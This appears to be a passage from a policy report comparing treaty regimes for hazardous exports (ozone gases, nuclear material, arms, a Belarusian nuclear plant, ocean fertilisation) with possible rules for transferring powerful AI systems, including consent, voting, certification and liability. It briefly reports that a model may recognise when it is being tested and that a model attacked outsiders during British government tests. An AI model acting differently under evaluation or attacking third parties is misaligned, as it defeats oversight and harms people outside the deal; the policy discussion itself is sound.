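Developing countries had used far less of the ozone-depleting gases and feared the cost of giving them up. *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*, a chapter from the World Trade Organization, describes the help they received. They had more time to meet the limits, including ten extra years for one group of gases, and a fund set up in 1990 helped pay for the change. By 2009 every country had joined.

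The Protocol is widely regarded as the most successful environmental treaty. In 2022 its scientific panel projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. The trade rules were only part of the reason, since manufacturers also found affordable substitutes. Not everyone obeyed the rules. In 2018 scientists reported that air measurements showed several years of rising emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, which official reports had not revealed. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell sharply.

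### Nuclear supplies: inspection as a condition of sale

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 addresses the risk that the importing state may itself be the threat. Article I forbids the recognised nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", even if the recipient consents. Nuclear fuel and reactor equipment are harder to regulate because they can be used to generate electricity or to help make a bomb.

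Article III(2) of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, bars members from supplying nuclear material or related equipment for peaceful purposes to a state without nuclear weapons unless the nuclear material involved will be under safeguards. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) count the material, visit the sites and use seals and cameras to detect diversion. If importer B wants uranium but won't accept inspectors, exporter A must refuse the sale however much B offers.

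The condition also applies to sales to states outside the treaty. The Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear suppliers that interprets the article, explained in a United Nations (2000) conference paper that it covers these buyers because they may have accepted no other duty to avoid making nuclear weapons. Inspection thus protects countries that have no part in the sale but could later be targets.

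A buyer's promise was not enough in India's case. In the 1950s, Canada supplied India with a research reactor, without international inspection, on the understanding that India would use it for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in the nuclear device it exploded in 1974.

Safeguards have also failed at times. Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspections, but it ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Until then, they had mostly checked the sites that Iraq declared. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb three years later. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many officials expected in the 1960s. Alliances and domestic politics explain part of that, so it is hard to tell how much the supply condition contributed.

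### Arms: the exporter has to judge

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires the exporting state to assess what the buyer is likely to do. The WTO's *Arms Trade Treaty*, a chapter by the treaty's secretariat, lists eight categories of conventional weapons that members must control, from battle tanks to small arms. Article 6 prohibits a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or the member's other treaty obligations. It also prohibits a transfer if the member knows, when authorising it, that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes.

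If Article 6 doesn't prohibit an export, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess whether the weapons would contribute to peace and security or undermine them. It must also assess whether someone could use them to commit serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, or for terrorism or organised crime. It then has to consider whether anything could reduce these risks, such as a joint programme with the importer. If an "overriding risk" remains, it must refuse the export.

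The importing government nearly always wants the weapons, so its consent is poor evidence about these dangers. The likely victims are often its own citizens, who need protection from the government that signed the contract. The exporter also has to consider peace and security and, under a separate article, assess the risk that the weapons will be diverted to someone else. These duties may benefit a neighbouring state, but neither requires the exporter to consult it.

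Officials in A can't avoid having to refuse a transfer by not investigating it. Control Arms (2026), a campaign coalition, argues in its guidance that Article 6 also implicitly requires a risk assessment, since a government otherwise can't tell whether a prohibition applies. The duty falls on the state as a whole, so a licensing office should gather the information reasonably available to other parts of the government.

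But A still judges its own sale and may have jobs and an alliance at stake. The treaty doesn't explicitly require any control after delivery and only encourages A to reassess if it learns something new. British sales to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen show both the value and the limits of an assessment. In 2019 the Court of Appeal in London, applying similar British rules, found that ministers had acted unlawfully because they had not tried to determine whether past Saudi air strikes broke the laws of war. The ministers then made that assessment, decided that any violations were isolated incidents, and resumed licensing in 2020.

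The Arms Trade Treaty has 118 parties, according to its UN Treaty Collection page. The United States, the largest arms exporter, has signed but not ratified it, and Russia has done neither. A buyer refused by a party to the treaty may therefore be able to buy from a country outside it.

### Could the same be done for AI?

Each of these treaties needed agreement on which hazards it covered and a way to find out what happened to them, but the methods differ a good deal.

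| Treaty | What it lists | Who can change the list | Main check on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | Persistent pollutants | Members, after expert review | National reports; tests of air and people |
| Minamata | Mercury, with certain products and processes | Members | Consent forms and national reports |
| Montreal | Ozone-depleting and some greenhouse gases | Members | Yearly trade and production data; air measurements |
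| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear material and special equipment | Supplier groups fill in the details | IAEA inspections |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Eight categories of weapons | Members | The exporter's assessment and yearly reports |

Governments have not agreed on a comparable list for AI. They could list models by how much computation was used to train them, which is fairly easy to measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. An American rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of some models above 10^26, but the government dropped it that May. Neither threshold measures danger directly. A small biology model that could help somebody make a pathogen might be more dangerous than a much larger model that is good mainly at translation.

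A list of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended networks without expert help, would be closer to what C cares about. Governments would then need to agree on a test for those abilities, and the British findings show that a model may infer that it is being tested. Unlike mercury, a listed model can also become more dangerous after a government has approved it, through further training, new tools or the removal of safeguards.

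Speed is another difficulty. The Stockholm Convention's experts spent ten years reviewing one group of industrial chemicals, short-chain chlorinated paraffins, before recommending that governments list it. An AI model would be out of date by then. The US government named two Anthropic models in an export order within days of a release, but it was acting alone. A treaty could perhaps combine the two methods by having all members agree on which abilities matter and a technical body decide which models have them.

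Checking use is easier for hosted access than for mercury. A mercury exporter usually can't track the metal after it arrives, whereas an AI supplier can keep records of what users ask and what the system does. An agreement could require the supplier to look for prohibited uses and let independent inspectors examine a sample of the records. B may well object, because those records could reveal its banks' weaknesses or its government's secrets. Inspectors would also need to recognise an attack that a user had split into innocent-looking requests.

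A copy of the model is much harder to check than nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and notice that some is missing, but copying a file leaves the original in place. Inspectors could visit B's data centre and examine its computers and usage records. That would help if the copy stayed there, but it would reveal little about another copy running elsewhere, and no equivalent of an air sample would show that the other copy existed.

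AI therefore meets the two conditions only in part. The Minamata Convention may be the most workable model, with stricter limits on permitted uses and better checks. A could supply a listed system only with B's written agreement, and only for purposes such as testing B's own networks or running its clinics. B would normally use the system through hosted access, and could receive a copy only if it accepted inspections. If B insisted on an unrestricted copy, A would have to refuse, just as it must refuse to supply mercury for a new chlorine factory.

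### Do such limits protect the powerful?

Rules for suppliers can also protect the suppliers' advantages, most clearly in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so no other country can qualify. It requires every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. Each of the five can also block an amendment. In 1998 the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called this arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

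In return, the treaty recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV, and Article VI commits all members, including the nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. More than fifty years later, the nuclear powers still have their weapons. In 2008, after pressure from the United States, the main supplier countries exempted India from their usual requirement that a buyer place all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. States that had given up nuclear weapons to join the treaty could fairly question what they had gained by doing so.

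The same could happen with AI. A might require inspectors in B's data centres while its own companies trained more powerful systems without inspectors. It might also describe a competitor as a security risk, or threaten refusal to win an unrelated concession from B. Even the Arms Trade Treaty (UK government, 2015) recognises states' legitimate interest in acquiring weapons to defend themselves, and many of those asking for Claude Mythos also wanted it for defence.

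Suppliers need not set the limits alone. All members of a treaty can negotiate them, including importers and countries that expect to neither import nor export. Any member of the Stockholm Convention can propose a chemical, and an exporter that has accepted a ban must also stop using the chemical at home. Under the Montreal Protocol, the rich producers had to cut their own production first and help pay for other countries' cuts. An AI treaty modeled on these would apply the same tests and inspections to A's laboratories as to B's, and give B safe access to some of the benefits.

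However, open negotiation does not guarantee a fair result. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal even though nearly every country has joined it. Open negotiation can also produce weak rules, because countries that profit from a hazard take part. Governments still allow mercury in small-scale gold mining partly to protect miners' livelihoods, and people downwind are exposed to the pollution. A few suppliers might agree on stricter AI limits much sooner. Those limits would be easier to defend if they bound the suppliers themselves and lasted only until a wider group of countries could agree on replacements.

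## Who else could be asked for consent, and would it work?

A treaty that prohibits the most dangerous transfers can still leave an exporting state, A, and an importing state, B, free to arrange many others between themselves. A third state, C, may want a say in those too. C's role could range from a right to comment to a right to refuse.

| Arrangement | Who has a say | Effect of C's refusal |
|---|---|---|
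| Consultation | States the hazard may harm | A or B must consider it, then may go ahead |
| Consent of the region | States in the area the hazard can reach | Stops the project, if the rule demands an actual yes |
| Consent of all | Every state | Stops the project |
| Majority vote | Every member of the treaty | Counts as one vote |
| Expert body | A panel that governments appoint | None, unless the panel agrees with C |
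| Certification | The states that write the standards | None, if B meets the standards |

### Consultation: the nuclear plant at Ostrovets

The Espoo Convention of 1991 turns the general duty to consult neighbours into a detailed procedure. Its members include all EU states, Canada and several countries further east. A member that plans a nuclear power station must notify the countries the plant may significantly affect and send them an assessment of its environmental impact. The member must let their governments and public comment and take due account of the comments in its final decision, but it doesn't need their agreement.

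Lithuania used this procedure against a nuclear plant that Russia supplied to Belarus at Ostrovets, about 40 kilometres from Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital. The plant has two Russian-designed reactors with a total capacity of 2,400 megawatts, and its general contractor is a division of the Russian state company Rosatom, according to Belarus.by, the country's official website. Russia also lent money to build it. Belarus wanted the plant partly to burn less imported gas. Lithuania feared that a severe accident would affect up to a third of its population.

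Russia had signed the Espoo Convention but never ratified it, so Lithuania could use the procedure only against Belarus, the importing state. In June 2011 Lithuania complained to the Convention's Implementation Committee, which checks whether members follow the rules. On 15 April 2013 the committee found that Belarus had chosen the site before telling Lithuania and had not informed the Lithuanian public and experts in time, according to the Lithuanian foreign ministry's *The Espoo Convention's Implementation Committee finds that Belarus breached the international convention*.

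Six weeks later Belarus agreed to update its assessment, according to a document published by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists. Construction officially began the same year, so the plant was already being built when the Convention's members confirmed the breach in June 2014. *Belarus Nuclear Plant In Non-Compliance With Espoo Convention* (Mitev, 2014) reports that the members asked Belarus to cooperate with Lithuania and to approach the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for an independent assessment.

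In 2017 Belarus invited the IAEA to examine the site, but limited what it could look at. Lithuania complained in a note in the Council of the European Union's *Intermediary Sessions of the Meetings of the Parties to the Convention* (2018) that the mission left out population density, earthquakes and the local geology. Belarus also submitted to a European review of its "stress tests", which examine how a plant would cope with extreme events. The reviewers found serious deficiencies and recommended changes to the design. The Convention's members met in Minsk, the capital of Belarus, in June 2017 and postponed a further decision on the plant.

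They took that decision in Geneva on 7 February 2019. The Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuania now has substantial legal arguments to deny access for electricity* reports that they found breaches of three articles. The committee had concluded that Belarus's documents contained too little information to justify choosing Ostrovets. Belarus's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) replied the same day that the Convention has no criterion for "sufficient" and that the committee had not explained what was missing. That is a fair complaint about a vague rule, but it doesn't address the earlier finding that Belarus had picked the site before telling its neighbour.

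The first reactor began supplying electricity in November 2020. The next month, at a session Lithuania organised, the convention's members found Belarus in breach again, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Parties to the Espoo Convention reaffirmed that Belarus had failed to comply*. The second reactor entered service in 2023. That December the members reaffirmed the violations again, this time unanimously, and noted that Belarus had made too little progress, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of the Environment in *Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations* (2023).

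Belarus decided in November 2025 to build a third reactor at Ostrovets. The first two had by then generated more than 63 billion kilowatt-hours, according to *Третий энергоблок БелАЭС будет схож с первыми двумя*, a report in Russia's state newspaper (Сизов, 2026). In November 2026 the head of Rosatom said talks on the third were extremely close to completion (ПРАЙМ, *Обсуждение проекта третьего блока Белорусской АЭС близко к завершению*, 2026).

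Lithuania told other EU governments in March 2026 that Belarus had still not answered many of its technical questions. Belarus had notified Lithuania of three possible locations for a planned radioactive waste store. But Lithuania's note, in the Council of the European Union's *Environmental and safety implications of the Belarusian Nuclear Power Plant in Ostrovets* (2026), cites media reports that work had already begun at Ostrovets, close to Vilnius. If those reports are right, Belarus repeated the mistake the committee identified 13 years earlier.

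Lithuania could refuse only the plant's electricity, which it barred. In February 2025 the Baltic states also disconnected their grids from those of Russia and Belarus. These measures deprived Belarus of a possible export market but did not close the plant.

The procedure had some value because it produced documents that Lithuania's experts could criticise and led to four formal decisions against Belarus. A Lithuanian veto would not obviously have been fairer, because Lithuania itself ran a Soviet-designed nuclear plant until 2009 at Ignalina, a few kilometres from the Belarusian border, and later planned a replacement there.

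The main weakness was that nobody could make Belarus wait while the committee worked. Two years is a tolerable delay for a plant that takes seven years to build, but an AI company can open an account for a customer in B within minutes and send a copy of a model within hours. C would therefore need notice before the transfer, and a complaint from C would have to suspend the transfer temporarily. Even then, a determined government could hear the complaint and go ahead anyway.

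### Consent of the region: fertilising the ocean

Ocean fertilisation means adding iron or other nutrients to the sea so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. It might slow climate change, but it might also cause harmful algal blooms or use up nutrients that currents would otherwise carry to another country's fishing grounds. Two treaties on dumping at sea, the London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996, provide the main international rules. In 2008 their members agreed to allow fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research.

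In 2013 the Protocol's members adopted an amendment that would make this binding. Under its text (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Amendment to the 1996 Protocol*, 2014), a government that receives a proposal must assess it and consult everyone with a stake, at home and abroad, before deciding on a permit. If the experiment may have any effect in another state's waters or on the high seas, the government should also identify and notify the countries that could be affected.

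The amendment also deals with consent. The government should ask for it from every country that has "jurisdiction or interests" in the area the experiment might affect, though this leaves states' existing rights and duties under international law unchanged.

This goes further than Espoo, but it does not clearly require consent. Under the same paragraph, governments "shall" consult but only "should" seek consent. A government may issue a permit only after meeting the consultation requirements, but if it asked C for consent and C refused, it could argue that it had met them. C is in a stronger position if the experiment would take place in its own waters, because the law of the sea already requires C's consent for research there.

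An earlier version came from the IMO, the UN's shipping agency, in its 2010 framework for assessing fertilisation research. It refers to countries "with jurisdiction and/or in the Region of Potential Impact", and defines that region as the area where one would expect detectable changes. The 2013 wording adds countries with "interests" there, which could include a distant state whose fishing fleet uses the area. This is fairer to the distant state but makes the list of countries to ask longer and easier to dispute.

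Another rule in the 2013 text may protect outsiders better than the consent clause. The government must not consider a proposal further if there is too little information to determine its likely effects. The applicant has to provide the evidence, and C doesn't have to prove danger or persuade anybody to respect its refusal. Countries that the experiment might affect can also seek advice from independent international experts.

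The amendment is still not binding thirteen years after its adoption. Two-thirds of the Protocol's more than 50 members must accept it, and OSPAR (2026), the body that administers the treaty on the north-east Atlantic, counts nine ratifications. IMO's *Marine geoengineering* acknowledges that "gaps remain around consent processes". Members noted a growing number of marine projects in 2025, some run by private companies (IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*). In 2012, one company released about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate off western Canada without a permit.

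A regional rule could work for some AI transfers, just as countries that share a mosquito population could agree on collective consent for gene drives. If B wanted a system to operate dams on a river it shares with C, or a power grid connected to C's, engineers could list the countries that a malfunction would reach. But the potential impact of a system that can break into computers isn't limited to a region.

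### Consent of every state

Requiring every state's consent would avoid the problem of deciding whom to ask, but it could block most acceptable proposals. Suppose every state ought to agree to a proposal, but each of 190 states has an independent 1% chance of refusing. The chance that all 190 agree is 0.99^190, or about 15%, so requiring unanimity would block about 85% of such proposals.

| Chance that each state refuses | Acceptable proposals blocked by 7 states | Acceptable proposals blocked by 190 states |
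|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 17% |
| 1% | 7% | 85% |
| 5% | 30% | more than 99.9% |

If all 190 states had to consent, each could refuse no more than about 0.36% of acceptable proposals for even half of them to pass. Many more would pass if only a smaller regional group had to consent, so regional consent is workable for a hazard that stays within the region.

Real refusals are not independent, since allies often vote together. If the 190 states formed 19 blocs of ten that always agreed, and each bloc had a 1% chance of refusing, a unanimity rule would block approval only about 17% of the time. But this calculation leaves out the refusals that some states would make for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

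A state whose signature is essential can ask for payment. Suppose a transfer is worth $50 billion to A and B together, and exposes each of the other 188 states to an expected loss of $50 million. A and B could cover all those losses for $9.4 billion and keep more than $40 billion. But each of the 188 knows that the deal depends on its signature. If each demands $300 million, the total is $56.4 billion and the deal collapses. Each demand is small compared with $50 billion, and each state may think the others should lower theirs.

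Sweden's application to join NATO shows what can happen when every member must approve. Sweden applied in May 2022. Turkey objected, mainly over Sweden's treatment of Kurdish groups, and did not ratify until January 2024. Within days, the US government approved a long-delayed sale of fighter jets to Turkey. Hungary voted last, a few days after Sweden agreed to sell it four fighter jets, and Sweden joined in March 2024. The process took nearly two years, although most of the roughly 30 members had approved within months.

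Payment isn't always extortion. If C receives enough to cover its risk, plus a share of the benefit, bargaining has made the transfer fairer to it. But A and B would be paying C's government, whose ministers could spend the money while other people bore the risk. Poor states might also sell their consent for much less than rich ones, even if their people were more exposed.

If consent must be unanimous, a harmful proposal fails when even one government sees the harm. This advantage might justify requiring unanimity for a copy of a system that could help cause a pandemic, since nobody could recall the copy, but requiring it for every subscription to a hosted chatbot would be absurd.

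### Majority votes

Under a majority vote, no single state can block a proposal. If states make errors independently and each has a 1% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that half of them wrongly refuse is practically nil. Even if each of 190 states has only a 60% chance of being right about a proposal, a majority will be wrong about 0.2% of the time.

This assumes that states vote on whether the transfer is good for the world. If 100 of the 190 expect to receive the system, they can outvote the 90 that would bear the risk without receiving it. The vote would then make the transfer look legitimate while leaving C as exposed as before.

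Powerful states can also change other states' votes. In April 2025 governments at the IMO agreed on a carbon-pricing system for ships. Before the October vote on its formal launch, the United States threatened the system's supporters with visa restrictions and extra port fees. A group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia then blocked the launch by winning a vote, 57 to 49, to postpone the decision for a year. At the next talks, in December 2026, governments approved a weaker text, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). A government whose banks and hospitals run on A's AI systems would be at least as easy to threaten.

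Any voting rule also has to settle how much weight each state's vote gets. With one vote per state, two-thirds of the UN's members could outvote the rest while representing only about 8% of the world's people. With votes in proportion to population, India and China would together hold more than a third. Votes at the International Monetary Fund depend largely on economic size, and the largest decisions need 85% of the vote, so the United States can block them with its share of about 16%. The most exposed states could be given the most votes, in the spirit of the all-affected principle, but governments would first have to agree on how exposed each state was.

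The voting rule in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting gases is a useful compromise. Members can tighten the limits on gases already under control by a two-thirds vote, if that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limits bind every member, including those that voted against them. For AI, the two groups could be the states that supply or expect to receive the most powerful systems and the states that do neither. Importers could not outvote the countries they endanger, and no single outside country could demand payment for its consent.

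### Leaving it to experts

Even a well-designed vote of 190 governments is too slow for individual transfers. Governments could instead appoint a panel to decide on each one, as they have done for smallpox research. After smallpox was eradicated, the world's official stocks of the virus ended up in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. A World Health Organization committee reviews proposed experiments with the live virus there. This gives countries without such a laboratory some protection without requiring them to vote on each experiment.

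This works partly because there are so few places to watch. It also covers only the smallpox virus. In 2016 researchers in Canada spent about $100,000 assembling a related virus, horsepox, from mail-order DNA fragments. They told the committee about the work but did not need its approval, even though the method could in principle help someone recreate smallpox. A panel on AI would have the same problem if developers could reproduce a listed system's abilities in an unlisted one.

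The panel's members could also all make the same mistake. If nine experts all rely on the developer's own tests, their agreement adds little evidence beyond those tests. Most people who know the strongest models well work or have worked for the companies that make them, mostly in a few countries. Reserving seats for experts from C would help only if they could test the system themselves.

Experts are also no better placed than anyone else to decide how much danger people should accept. Engineers can estimate how likely a severe accident at Ostrovets is, but their training doesn't qualify them to decide whether residents of Vilnius should live with that chance so that Belarus can burn less gas. Governments could vote on the highest acceptable risk and leave the panel to judge whether a transfer exceeds it. But when nobody can measure the risk, the panel's choice of estimate would often determine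 whether the transfer exceeds the limit.

### Certifying countries instead of transfers

With 190 states there are 35,910 possible pairs of exporter and importer, and each pair could make many transfers. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes assessing countries rather than individual transfers. States would set up an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions whose regulators meet agreed minimum standards. Each country's own regulator, not the organisation, would license companies and models, and the organisation would check whether the regulator was doing its job.

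Participating states would enforce certification through trade. They would ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions, and applying both rules could itself be a condition of certification. A country that wanted to sell its products and buy chips would then have a strong reason to regulate its AI industry.

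The proposal borrows from existing organisations. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and other governments may restrict flights from countries that do badly. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks treat customers from those countries with more suspicion.

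C would benefit under this arrangement because the standards would apply to both A and B, but it wouldn't approve or refuse individual transfers. The standards could require suppliers to check their customers, keep records and report attacks on people abroad. They would also cover misuse inside A, which a rule about exports would miss.

A certificate shows only that a country's supervision is adequate in general. Britain would probably have qualified in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during the British government's tests. The proposal is also limited to civilian AI, so it would not stop B's intelligence service from using a system against C. The trade ban may be hardest to apply to the countries where it matters most, because if the United States or China were uncertified, few countries could do without everything their companies had made with the help of AI.

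Certification may also exclude C from writing the standards. The Financial Action Task Force has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its rules. If AI certification worked similarly and C were not a member, C could have no say in either the transfer between A and B or the test B had to pass.

Newer proposals mostly set out what participants should do. GCSP describes a plan for a global compact on extreme AI risks, which the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, was due to launch in Geneva in July 2026. Governments would test the most powerful systems before release, and companies would report serious incidents within about 72 hours. The compact would cover models trained with more than roughly 10^26 to 10^27 calculations and far more capable than earlier ones. Prompt reports could help C a great deal if C received them, but none of these measures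 gives an outside state a right to object to a transfer.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI governance, which is open to every government. C can raise its concerns at the Dialogue even if it has no AI industry and belongs to no group of trusted partners, but neither the panel nor the Dialogue can delay a transfer.

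A certification scheme could add that power in a limited form. Any state, certified or not, could submit evidence that a certified country was failing to supervise its users. The organisation would have to investigate by a fixed date, and suppliers would have to withhold new copies of listed systems from that country until the investigation ended. C would still need evidence, but its complaint would pause new supplies, whereas construction continued while a committee considered Lithuania's complaint.

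### Paying for the harm

A promise of compensation can protect outsiders without giving them a say beforehand. If suppliers had to compensate every hospital their systems helped to shut down, they would have a reason to choose their customers carefully, and the hospitals would at least recover their financial losses.

Ordinary lawsuits work badly across borders. As Tran explains, people harmed by AI usually have to prove fault in a system they can't inspect, and it may be unclear which country's courts and laws apply. Under strict liability, they would still have to prove who caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. States accepted a rule of this kind for spacecraft in 1972. When a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor scattered debris across northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union paid 3 million.

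The debris was plainly Soviet, but after a cyberattack, C might not know which model the attackers used, or whether they used one at all. A compensation fund could pay without fully settling that question. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international programmes compensated people for serious vaccine side effects without requiring proof of fault, including in countries with weak courts. Tran doubts that taxpayers should finance such compensation for AI, because vaccination protects the public while AI companies mostly pursue private profit. If governments covered the losses, the companies could take larger risks and keep the gains. Funding the compensation through a levy on suppliers would avoid that.

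Compulsory insurance would help ensure that there was money to pay claims. Insurers might also reward caution before anything went wrong, by charging less for hosted access with good monitoring than for an unrestricted copy. They have begun to cover some AI losses, such as those from chatbot errors. But insurers do best with risks that are limited in size and common enough to price, and a single flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

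Nuclear power is an example of what happens beyond that limit. American companies were unwilling to build reactors until Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Operators bought all the private insurance they could get, which was about $60 million at the time, and the government promised another $500 million. The law capped liability at the total, so victims of a larger accident would have had to rely on Congress for help. That total has since grown to about $16 billion. Japan expects the Fukushima accident of 2011 to cost more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion, and its government had to rescue the plant's owner. The Soviet Union paid other countries nothing for Chernobyl.

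International nuclear treaties also place liability on the plant's operator and protect its suppliers from claims. Under the same rule for AI, C could claim only against whoever ran the system. That would be the company in A if it hosted the system, but if the system ran as a copy in B, it might be a small ministry or company there that could pay very little.

No defendant could pay for a global catastrophe. In the earlier example of a $100 trillion catastrophe, a company worth $1 trillion could pay third states less than one and a half cents for each dollar they lost, even if it sold everything. Courts and insurers might also no longer be working.

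The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should act earlier, by adding punitive damages when a small accident reveals that a company had risked a much larger one. Suppose the transfer in the example had a 10% chance of causing a minor incident. To make the company take account of the third states' expected loss of $73 billion, a court would have to award about $730 billion after the incident. A company worth $1 trillion could just about pay that. If the chance of a minor incident were only 5%, the award would have to be twice as large, which is more than the company could pay.

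A and B could instead pay before the transfer. At a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the fee would be $73 billion, more than their $50 billion benefit, so they would give up the deal. At 0.01%, the fee would be $7.3 billion. After subtracting the fee and their own expected loss of $2.7 billion, they would still gain $40 billion.

Someone would have to choose the probability, and A and B would argue for a low one. But C would have the money while it could still use it, for example to give its hospitals backup systems that work without the internet. Those would be useful even if the estimate were wrong.
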